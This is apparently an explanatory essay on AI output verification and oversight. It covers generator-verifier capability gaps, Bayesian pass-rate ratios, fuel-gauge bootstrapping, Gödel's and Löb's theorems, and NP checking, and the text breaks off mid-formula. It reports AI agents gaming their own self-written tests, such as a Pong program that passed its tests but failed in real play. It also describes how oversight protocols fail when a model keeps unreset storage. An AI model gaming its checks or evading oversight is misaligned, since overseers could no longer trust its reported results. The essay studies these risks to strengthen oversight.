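# Does verifying AI outputs require an outside vantage point? Capability gaps between verifier and generator, and what they mean for oversight

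## What it means to verify an AI's output, and what counts as outside

Verifying an AI's output means running a check whose result depends on whether the output is correct. The output may be a number, a program, a mathematical proof or a legal opinion, and the check may be a calculation, a laboratory test or a careful reading by a person. A common view is that no system can verify its own output, and that a trustworthy check must draw on something outside the system. How much must lie outside, and how capable the checker must be, are open to dispute.

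Suppose a student sits a history exam at home and then marks it from memory. The student wrote that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067, still remembers it that way, and ticks the answer. The same student then marks the paper again with only the teacher's answer key added, sees that the date is 1066, and changes the tick to a cross.

The student writing the answers is the *generator*, the system that produces an output. The student marking them is the *verifier*, which accepts or rejects it. The *specification* defines what counts as correct, and here it is the teacher's key. A check is *sound* if it rejects wrong answers and *complete* if it accepts right ones. Marking from memory is fairly complete, since a student who knows an answer will usually recognise it, but it is unsound where the student's knowledge is wrong. Using the key corrects those mistakes only if the key itself is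 good. A misprint lets a wrong answer through, and if the key lists only "William I", a marker who follows it literally may reject "William the Conqueror".

Soundness guarantees often allow some probability of error. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which an honest AI model always convinces the verifier of a correct output, while a cheating model can convince the verifier of a wrong one with probability at most 1/3. In the paper's experiment, this probability is set below one in a trillion.

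AI agents that rewrite their own code often write their own tests too, which leaves them without an independent standard to check their work against. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models try to improve programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model edited both the program and the tests that scored it, while the researchers measured real play separately and kept the results hidden from the model. In Pong, GPT-5.5's program ended with a perfect score on the model's own tests but scored −21.0 in real play, slightly worse than pressing buttons at random (−20.7).

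The researchers then added a small audit that compared each new version with the last accepted one on a fixed set of hidden games and returned only "accept" or "reject". It used no second model or human judge. In Breakout, the average final score rose from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5 and from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. Each average covers only three runs that varied widely, but all six models did better with the audit than with no protection. When the researchers let the models see the audit's scores, five of the six did worse than when the scores were hidden. This is why the definition of an *outside element* has two parts: it is anything in a check that the generator did not produce and that it can neither predict nor alter.

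### The task gap and the capability gap

Discussions of oversight often treat two different gaps as one. The *task gap* is a property of the problem. It is the difference in effort or difficulty between producing a correct answer and checking one. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between a particular generator and a particular verifier.

A task gap and a capability gap can each exist without the other. Sudoku has a large task gap because, as Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, solving a puzzle takes many trials, while checking a filled grid only takes a look at each row, column and box. If the same person solves the puzzle and later checks it, there is a task gap but no capability gap. Wei also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as computing it, so addition at that size has almost no task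 gap. If an accountant does the addition and a seven-year-old checks it, however, the capability gap is wide. The child has to redo the whole sum, and if the two results differ, the child is more likely to have made the mistake.

The task gap can even be reversed, so that checking is harder than generating. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could propose in a sentence would take years to test. Preparation can widen the gap by making checking easier, as an answer key does for a competition problem or a good set of test cases does for code. The generator can also help by supplying a *certificate*, extra information that makes its answer easy to check. For instance, a sorting program can return a record of where each item stood in the original list, and a checker can then confirm in one quick pass that nothing has gone missing. The generator wrote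 the certificate, so only the original list is an outside element, and the check depends on comparing the two.

### What a check is worth

A verifier that passes nearly every correct answer can still be useless if it also passes nearly every wrong one. The useful measure is the probability that a correct output passes divided by the probability that a wrong one does. Doctors use the same quantity to judge diagnostic tests. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* defines it as the true positive rate over the false positive rate, and recommends it because it summarises a test regardless of how common the disease is.

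Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds of being correct after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of correct outputs ÷ pass rate of wrong outputs)

Suppose that 60 of every 100 answers are correct, and that the verifier passes 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 54 correct and 20 wrong answers pass, so a passed answer is correct with probability 54/74, or about 73%. Passing raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1.5 to 2.7, a factor of 1.8 (90% divided by 50%). If the verifier instead passes 90% of both kinds, 54 correct and 36 wrong answers pass, and the probability stays at 60%, however thorough the check looks.

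In this example, most of the possible improvement would come from better soundness. Passing every correct answer, instead of 90% of them, would raise the 73% only to 75%, while cutting the pass rate of wrong answers from 50% to 5% would raise it to 96%.

Several mediocre checks can add up to a good one if their errors are independent, because their ratios then multiply. Passing eight checks like the one above would raise confidence in an answer from 60% to over 99%, though a correct answer would have only a 43% chance of passing all eight. But *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows that when a family of critics shares a blind spot, adding more critics from that family cannot remove the errors inside it. If a tenth of the 40 wrong answers lay in such a blind spot, four of them would pass every check. A verifier's ratio also varies with the generator, because a language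 model's rate of false passes depends on whose answers it is checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the ratio separately for each pair.

Guo and colleagues consider a gate that decides using only evidence visible to the agent under test. They prove a bound on its errors, which means that the pass rate of good candidates minus the pass rate of bad ones cannot exceed the statistical distance between the evidence that the two kinds leave behind. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions of evidence.) If the distributions are the same, the distance is zero, the pass rates are equal and a pass carries no information. The bound is conditional, as they stress. An agent's own tests may well separate good candidates from bad, and where they do, the bound allows those tests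 to be useful.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that verification needs an outside vantage point may mean any of three things:

- **A check needs some outside element.** The student alone at the kitchen table with the answer key has one.
- **A check needs a separate agent.** A classmate marking from memory would qualify, and the student with the key would not.
- **A check needs an agent at least as capable as the generator.** The teacher would qualify, but a classmate who is worse at history would not.

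The mildest version still leaves open what counts as outside. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) calls for verification signals from a channel separate from the one that generates text. That channel can be external facts or the model's internal state, such as its attention patterns or how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next words. The internal signals come from the same model as the text, so they count as outside only as long as the model cannot shape them. The proposal relies on standard training not optimising them.

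A separate agent may bring less independence than it seems to. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a study of AI agents that must show they have completed a workflow, counts a second model as an independent verifier only if it has rules of evidence fixed in advance, access to proof from tools or other external sources, an unalterable record of failed attempts, and the authority to stop the work from being closed. On this account, much of the verifier's independence comes from these conditions.

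The most demanding version has some experimental support. *The Self-Verification Cliff*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how well models pick out the correct solution from their own attempts. A stronger verifier from a different model family improved the selection by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse than the generator's own choice. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) goes much further and asserts that the security of any finite rule-based system requires a verifier "at a higher observational level", which no amount of internal improvement can replace. That claim concerns what a verifier can observe more than how capable it is, and a selection experiment could not establish it.

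All three claims are universal, so one dependable counterexample would refute any of them. A weak verifier that reliably catches a strong generator's errors would refute the last. The following sections test each claim against cases.

### Forms an outside element can take

| Form | Example | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| A different computation | Confirming that a list is in order without sorting it | The checker reuses the generator's method or code |
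| Secret randomness | An examiner picks pages to inspect after the student hands in the work | The generator can guess or learn the choice |
| Independent errors | A second marker who learned from other books | Both markers learned the same mistake |
| Extra information or access | An answer key, or the power to reset a model and question it again | The generator sees the key, or keeps notes that survive the reset |
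| A measurement of the world | Running a program, or weighing a sample | The generator can influence the instrument |
| A specification set by someone else | A hidden audit of game-playing programs | The generator rewrites or narrows the tests |

Actual checks tend to combine these. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) describes checkers that must run in far less time than it takes to read the whole input and output. A correct sorting program has to read the entire list, so a checker under this limit must perform a different computation.

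One test of whether a list is sorted picks an entry at random and runs a binary search for it. The search compares the entry with the middle one, moves to the left or right half, and repeats, which takes about twenty comparisons in a list of a million entries. If the list is in order, the search always finds the entry. If a substantial share is out of order, at least one of a few such searches will very probably fail. The guarantee is weaker than that of checking the whole list, because the test will usually miss a single misplaced entry.

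Guan and colleagues rely on the verifier's access to the AI model. The verifier runs the model on a machine it controls, so it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. The model answers each question without having seen the others, so it cannot adjust its answers to make them consistent. They warn that this guarantee fails if the model can write to storage that the verifier does not restore.

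### Why the question is practical

Reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress in language models, has a model attempt tasks many times and strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. This requires some way to score the attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that the gains have been concentrated in areas with a sound verifier that takes little compute to run: mathematics with checkable answers, code with tests, and formal proof.

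Wei condensed the point into a "verifier's law": how easily developers can train AI for a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei measures neither ease of training nor verifiability, so "proportional" is figurative. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the preceding decade had the first four properties, and AI had solved most of those benchmarks.

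Training can also exploit a verifier's errors, because it searches for whatever passes. Reddy M and Karmakar therefore require a verifier to be robust under optimisation, as well as to be sound and use few resources. They demonstrated the problem in a toy programming language with six instructions, where the task was to reproduce a hidden program's behaviour. One verifier ran each candidate program. The other, a simple statistical model, judged candidates by the instructions they contained. With only one candidate, both verifiers' picks matched the hidden program on 8% of test points on average. With 2,048 candidates, the picks of the verifier that ran the code matched on 83%. The statistical model's picks improved up to about 512 candidates and then fell back to 10%, while the scores it gave them kept rising. In a larger language, its picks levelled off at about a third of what running the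 code achieved. A pass rate measured on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how good outputs are when they have been selected for passing.

People must also judge work they could not do themselves. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable AI systems. Much of this research aims to produce training signals, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, but the same problem arises in everyday use, when a person has to decide whether to accept a single answer from a model. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judged that people could still follow what the models of its time were doing by reviewing it directly, and needed help mainly with the volume.

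Stronger generators can also undermine the checks on their outputs. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, citing AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Their example of the oversight problem is a model trained to read hundreds of pages of records and identify which laws a company has broken. A human expert could read them all, but the cost would be unreasonable for a single training label.

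That expert at least knows how to do the task. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols for a verifier in a similar position, which has a full description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. It offers no protocol for a verifier that has no such description and must oversee a task nobody knows how to perform, and it lists that problem as open.

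## A fuel gauge tested against itself and a theory that proves its own consistency

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its news is true. The extra copies can reveal a printing fault, such as a 3 that became an 8 in the first copy, but not a mistake by the reporter, which would appear in every copy.

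Wittgenstein's remark, in section 265, had a narrower purpose. It concerns a person who invents a word for a private sensation and later tries to confirm its meaning from memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the problem is that nothing shows the word ever had a fixed meaning, so there may be nothing for the memory to match. Many readers mistake this for a worry about unreliable memory. A verifier in that position lacks a specification, and a better memory would not help. The newspaper case is simpler because another source could confirm the facts behind the story. A car's fuel gauge, the example philosophers have argued over most, is simpler for the same reason.

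### A gauge that passes its own test

Jonathan Vogel introduced the fuel gauge example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne doesn't know whether her fuel gauge works and has no other way of telling how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She compares the reading with this belief, concludes that the gauge is right, and counts one correct reading. The next day the gauge reads a quarter, and she does the same. In Barnett's version (2013), from *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, she continues for ten days, counts ten correct readings out of ten, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

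Vogel aimed the example at *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In the story, the gauge is in fact reliable, so every belief along the way comes from a reliable process, and reliabilism implies that Roxanne's conclusion is justified. Most philosophers think something has gone wrong. Her procedure is usually called *bootstrapping*.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". Before she starts, she knows that no reading could count against the gauge, because she will find a match whatever it shows. Yet if the gauge is reliable, reliabilism implies that she will end up with a justified belief that it is. Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification allows this, since an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. In another of his examples, a king wants to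 know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The stories will be equally persuasive either way, so the king learns nothing from them.

Titelbaum's principle has an exact form in probability theory. A person's confidence in a claim before a test should equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. A test that could not lower their confidence therefore could not raise it either.

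The ratio of pass rates for correct and wrong outputs turns the example into a general argument:

1. A pass supports an output only if correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones, so that the ratio is above 1.
2. A check that compares a source only with itself passes every output, correct or wrong.
3. The ratio of such a check is therefore 1, and a pass supports nothing.
4. To have a ratio above 1, a check must include something that tends to disagree with the source when the source is wrong.
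5. Anything of that kind is an outside element, so every check worth making includes one.

Premise 1 follows from Bayes' theorem and is hard to dispute. Premise 2 fits Roxanne's case exactly, but it is less secure for sources whose outputs can contradict one another.

Premise 4 also helps explain what makes a check independent, a question Titelbaum thinks philosophers have neglected even though they often say that Roxanne should have made an independent check, for instance with a dipstick. A dipstick is independent to the extent that its reading would differ from a faulty gauge's. A second dial wired to the same sensor would not be independent, however well made. A dipstick is also much cruder than a gauge, and Roxanne can use it herself. The argument therefore supports only the mildest of the three claims about outside vantage points. It gives no reason to think that the check needs a separate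 agent, let alone a more capable one.

### What circular support can and cannot do

In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) agrees that this kind of circle is hard to escape but denies that it is always fatal. He considers how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can look for myself to confirm it, but then I am relying on perception too. A camera does not help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Even a survey that found 97% of such beliefs true would have relied on the surveyors' senses.

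Anyone who conducts such a survey has to rely on perception to accept its premises. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. It differs from the circularity of "p, therefore p" because the statement "perception is reliable" is not among the premises.

Alston's defence of such arguments depends on what makes a belief justified. Suppose a belief is justified whenever it arises from experience in the normal way and there is no strong reason to doubt it. The surveyors can then be justified in their premises without first justifying their trust in perception, and they can use the survey to justify that trust. Alston argues that demanding more would be arbitrary. If seeing a tree is enough only when combined with a justified belief that sight is reliable, then that combination should in turn require a justified belief that it is reliable, and so on without end.

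Alston grants that the argument cannot rationally persuade a person who truly doubts their senses, because that person will reject the premises. In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he conceded something more damaging, that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a track record obtained by crystal-ball gazing can show that it is. The same argument works for good and bad sources alike, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Alston may be right about justification and still leave premises 1 to 3 untouched, because a verifier's job is to tell good sources from bad ones.

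Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett breaks her reasoning into three steps. If her belief about the fuel on the first day is justified, so is her belief that the gauge was right that day. If she is justified in believing the gauge was right on each of the ten days, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in that time. And if she is justified in believing that, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. Rejecting any of these steps has consequences that are hard to accept. Someone who rejects the first, for example, may have to say that Roxanne can justifiably believe the tank is full, see that this makes the reading correct, and yet have no justification for believing the reading is correct. Barnett defends a qualified version of the simplest answer, which is that Roxanne should not have trusted the first reading.

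Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. He later wrote that it arises for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs without prior justification for thinking the source reliable. Requiring people to establish a source's reliability before they use it would avoid this problem but create another, because they would need some truths to compare the source with, and to get those they would need a source they already knew to be reliable. Ancient sceptics knew this second problem as the problem of the criterion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution to it is completely satisfactory.

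Others propose a smaller repair. Markie (2005), in *Easy Knowledge*, offers a solution that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper Bootstrapping*, argue that modest restrictions on such reasoning are enough to block the case against reliabilism, and that a complete ban would be unwarranted. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* adds to reliabilism the condition that a person must have tested a method appropriately against their other methods. This proposal is the closest of the three to the dipstick check, and in both a single person can supply the outside element. None of these disputes affects the ratio, because a broken gauge would have given Roxanne the same perfect record whatever she is entitled to believe.

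### Finding faults and certifying their absence

According to Premise 2, a source compared only with itself always passes. That is true of Roxanne's procedure, but she could test the gauge better even without a dipstick. If she reads it twice in a minute while the car is parked, and it shows three-quarters and then a quarter, at least one reading is wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight. If vision were randomly unreliable, people would notice the mass of inconsistent beliefs it produced, but if it were systematically unreliable, they might never find out.

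A second example from Barnett allows a calculation. Raymond is visiting an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer every one incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes. Barnett criticizes Raymond for then believing the answer.

Suppose that the three types are equally common. Every knight and every knave says yes, and so do half the fools. A yes raises the probability that the islander is a knight from 33% to 40%, because it rules out half the fools. If Raymond repeats the question ten times and always hears yes, he can be almost certain that he is not talking to a fool, and the probability rises to just under 50%. Repeating the question can never raise it above 50%, because a knave answers as consistently as a knight. If Raymond then asks whether two and two make four, a yes rules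 out a knave, so the islander is almost certainly a knight.

So an internal check can have a ratio above 1, and premise 2 is false as a general statement. Consistency checks find errors that vary from one answer to the next but miss errors that stay the same. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, although it may not show which. Raymond gets past the 50% limit because he knows, independently of the islander, that two and two make four.

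### Gödel's second theorem

Mathematicians have met the same problem in a form they can prove results about. A *theory* is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. If a theory proves both A and not-A, it also proves "A or B" for any statement B, because "A or B" follows from A. It then proves B, because B follows from "A or B" and not-A.

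Could a theory prove its own consistency? Kurt Gödel answered the question in 1931 with what is now called his second incompleteness theorem. In its modern form, the theorem applies to any theory T that meets three conditions:

- T is consistent.
- A computer program could list its axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to carry out elementary reasoning about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is more than enough.

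Such a theory cannot prove the statement "T is consistent" when that statement is translated into arithmetic in the standard way. Gödel did this by giving every formula and proof a code number. The claim that T contains no proof of 0 = 1 then becomes a claim that no whole number has a certain arithmetical property.

The proof uses a sentence G that T can prove equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove "T proves G". That contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G". The second half of that statement is equivalent to G, so if T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

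Even without Gödel's theorem, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement it can express, including the statement that it is consistent. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the point informally in the eighteenth century when he wrote that it is ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Gödel's theorem implies that, among theories that meet the other two conditions, only inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency. A proof within Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent would therefore show that it is inconsistent.

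The asymmetry between finding faults and certifying their absence also applies to consistency. A single contradiction proves that a theory is inconsistent, but deriving theorems without reaching a contradiction, however many, does not prove that it is consistent. In 1902, Bertrand Russell showed that Gottlob Frege's system of logic was inconsistent by telling him of a paradox in it.

### Gentzen's proof from outside

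In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. The principle concerns *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω + ω, ω × ω, ω to the power ω, and so on. The first ordinal beyond every tower of such powers is called ε₀. Gentzen's principle is that anyone who starts at an ordinal below ε₀ and keeps stepping down must stop after finitely many steps. From ω, for example, the first step lands on a whole number, so only finitely many steps remain.

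In outline, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in arithmetic. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If one such proof existed, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so arithmetic contains no proof of a contradiction.

The outside element is the principle that descents below ε₀ always end. Gentzen added it to a basic theory of computation on whole numbers that almost nobody doubts. The resulting system is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic, since each proves things that the other cannot. Gentzen's system can prove that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction without being able to prove all of its theorems, which counts against the view that a verifier must be at least as capable as what it verifies. However, the consistency proof depends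 on the principle about ordinals, and a person who doubts that principle will need some other reason to accept it.

A consistency proof also does not show that a theory's outputs are correct, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. A theory remains consistent when we add the negation of a statement it cannot prove, so Peano arithmetic remains consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

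### Löb's theorem and blanket trust

We might also want a theory T to support its own methods by proving "if T proves A, then A" for every statement A. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, under the same conditions on arithmetic, T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only if T already proves A.

The proof starts from a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". T can then reason as follows:

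1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent statement, "if T proves L, then A".
2. T can verify its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Combined with step 1, this means that T proves A.
3. T endorses its own proofs of A, so A holds.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish "if T proves L, then A". That is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can verify this proof, so it proves "T proves L". By step 4, A follows.

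If a theory T proved "if T proves A, then A" for every statement A, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent theory can prove this conditional only when it also proves A itself, so the conditional adds nothing. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where A is "0 = 1". The conditional then amounts to saying that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent.

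In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave the name "Löbian obstacle" to a difficulty the theorem creates for AI systems that would redesign themselves. A program might be designed to replace itself only with a successor it can prove safe, where the successor will act on whatever it proves safe. To approve the successor without working through each of its future decisions, the program has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same consistent theory, Löb's theorem implies that the program can't prove this. The program can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then the theory gets weaker with each generation.

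Gödel's and Löb's theorems still allow a program to check that every step of a proof follows the rules, without settling whether the rules are consistent. But T cannot guarantee its own axioms and rules, which the program relies on for that check.

### Willard's exception

Some consistent theories do prove their own consistency. The logician Dan Willard built a family of them by removing part of the arithmetic that Gödel's proof needs. In these theories, subtraction and division are the basic operations, and addition and multiplication are relations defined from them. The theories cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, so they cannot construct self-referring sentences such as G, and Gödel's argument does not apply. They can still contain strong theorems, though they cannot include Peano arithmetic or even Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker fragment of it.

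Willard's theories refute the slogan that no consistent system can prove its own consistency. Gödel's conditions determine whether a consistent theory can have such a self-proof. But the self-proof is not evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. If Willard had made a mistake in the axioms and produced an inconsistent theory, it would also have proved its own consistency, so the ratio is 1, as it was for Roxanne. The reason to believe these theories are consistent is a separate proof that Willard gave in ordinary mathematics.

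### Who verifies the verifier?

If every check needs something outside the thing it checks, that outside thing seems to need its own check. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, uses this regress to argue for a general limit on verification. The paper proposes studying verifiers as mathematical objects and classifies them by what they check and what they are: single mathematicians, the mathematical community, programs, hypothetical oracles and superintelligent machines. Any of them can make mistakes, so each verifier needs another to check it. A verifier that checked itself would end the regress, but an error could cause it to certify itself wrongly. Yampolskiy concludes that no proof or program ever receives a 100% guarantee, and that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

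The premises support the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. The regress rules out certainty for sums on paper as much as for AI. Yampolskiy's specific argument about AI is that an AI can serve as a verifier and that verifiers cannot be verified, but this also applies to a pocket calculator. If "unverifiable" means only "not certain beyond all possible error", the word does not distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Yampolskiy also says that probabilistic methods should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and for most purposes verification means that kind of assurance.

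A small trusted checker is one way to stop the regress at a reasonable point. A program that searches for proofs can be enormous and full of errors without doing harm if a separate, much simpler program checks every proof it finds. Yampolskiy cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 software errors per thousand lines. At those rates, a search program of 500,000 lines would contain 1,150 to 25,000 errors, and a checker of 500 lines would contain one to 25, but a person can read the whole checker. The checker also doesn't need the search program's ability to find proofs, so the capability gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. The checker does not verify the hardware, the choice of axioms, or whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

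The other way is for a community to use several independent checkers, with none above the others, and accept a result when checkers that would make different mistakes agree. Mathematicians have always worked like this, with mixed results. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. People and proof-checking programs work well together because they make different mistakes. The programs are better at catching an invalid step in a long deduction, while mathematicians are better at sensing that a whole approach is flawed. Adding a second checker of the same kind helps less because it tends to miss the same errors.

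Both methods end with something that nobody has checked further. Wittgenstein compared such starting points to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." This defends relying on them in practice but does not show that they are true. An overseer can therefore more usefully ask whether the unchecked part is smaller and easier to inspect than what it checks. A 500-line program passes that test more easily than a second large AI model.

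### Checkers that are right most of the time

Language models and people are not formal theories, and much of the logic does not carry over to them. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern systems that accept every logical consequence of what they accept, so a single contradiction leads them to accept every statement. A model that gives two different dates for the same battle does not go on to assert that 0 = 1, and its answers about chemistry may be as good as before. Löb's theorem also concerns systems that endorse their own proofs without qualification. A model that estimates that 90% of its answers to some kind of question are correct is instead making a claim about its accuracy, which an answer key can test. Neither theorem shows that a fallible system cannot usefully check its own work.

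The ratio carries over because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about logic. A self-check is informative to the extent that its errors differ from those in the original work. Before calculators, people used to check multiplication by "casting out nines". They replaced each number with its remainder after division by 9, which they found by adding up the digits, and then checked that the remainders multiplied correctly. For 47 × 35 = 1,645, the remainders of 47 and 35 are 2 and 8. Their product is 16, which leaves 7, and so does 1,645, because its digits also add up to 16. The same person does the multiplication and the check, with no extra information, yet the check catches about eight in nine wrong answers if the errors are random, which gives a ratio of about 9.

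If the person swaps two digits and writes 1,465, the digits still add up to 16. The check misses every error of this type, however often anyone repeats it, so for swapped digits the ratio is 1. A single overall figure for how well a system checks itself can hide this difference.

Roxanne's gauge has one advantage over an AI model in that it does not respond to being tested. Training that rewards agreement may teach a model to repeat its mistakes consistently. Raymond's fools would then learn to answer like knaves, and repeating his question would no longer expose them.

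## Satisfiability, matrix products and halting: when checking is cheaper than finding

Casting out nines takes far less work than the multiplication it checks, but it misses every error that swaps two digits. For some problems, a check can take just as little work and catch every error. Computer scientists have studied these problems since the 1970s, and their standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT.

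A 3-SAT puzzle has variables, each true or false, and a list of *clauses*. Each clause gives three conditions, at least one of which must hold. For instance, a host drawing up a guest list might require that Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away. The question is whether some choice of guests meets every clause.

Suppose there are 100 possible guests and 420 clauses. Checking a proposed guest list takes at most 420 lookups, one for each clause. Finding a list by trying every possibility could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰, which would take a computer 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second. Good software rules out huge blocks of lists at once and usually settles a puzzle of this size in under a second. But with every known method, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows faster than any fixed power of the number of guests, while the time to check a list grows only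 in proportion to the number of clauses.

The outside element in this check is the list of clauses, which the generator did not write. The check doesn't need a separate agent, because the program that found the guest list can also compare it with the clauses. A patient ten-year-old could check a list that only the most powerful AI could find, so for this problem the verifier can be less capable than the generator. The check doesn't show whether the clauses capture what the host wanted.

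### P, NP and coNP

Theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. *Exponential-Time Algorithms for NP Problems* defines *NP* as the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" cases have short certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a guest list that satisfies every clause is such a certificate. *coNP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" cases have such certificates. The question "Is it impossible to satisfy these clauses?" is in coNP because a guest list that satisfies them all proves that the answer is no.

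Every problem in P is also in NP, since a verifier that can solve the problem doesn't need a certificate. Nobody knows whether NP contains anything more, which is the P versus NP question. 3-SAT is central to it because a polynomial method for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch gives two main reasons for thinking that P and NP differ. Many people have looked for a polynomial method for 3-SAT and failed, and such a method would also solve all the other NP problems. He finds the second reason more compelling and grants that neither is a proof.

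Now suppose that no guest list works. A solver could prove this by going through all 10³⁰ lists, but the host could never read the result. The solver can sometimes give a shorter proof by deriving new clauses from old ones. If "Ann or Bob" and "not Ann or Carl" both hold, then "Bob or Carl" must hold too. A chain of such steps that ends in a contradiction proves that the clauses have no solution. Some puzzles have short proofs of this kind, but Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for almost all random puzzles with enough clauses to be unsolvable, every such proof is exponentially long. Other methods of proof may do better, but nobody knows one that always gives short proofs.

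Many claims an overseer would like to check resemble "no guest list works". An AI that reports a security flaw in a program can demonstrate it, but an AI that reports that there are none is claiming that every possible attack fails, and it may have no short way to show that.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Solving a 3-SAT puzzle is conjectured to be harder than checking a solution, but in October 2026 the gap between the best known algorithms for the two tasks shrank. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest 3-SAT puzzles with n variables. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, in the form of a faster algorithm. Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm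 for 3-SAT* (2026), according to which an internal Claude model had found the core of the proof on October 16 with no human input. In the title, "o(n)" stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is 2 to the power

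n × (log log n ÷ √log n)

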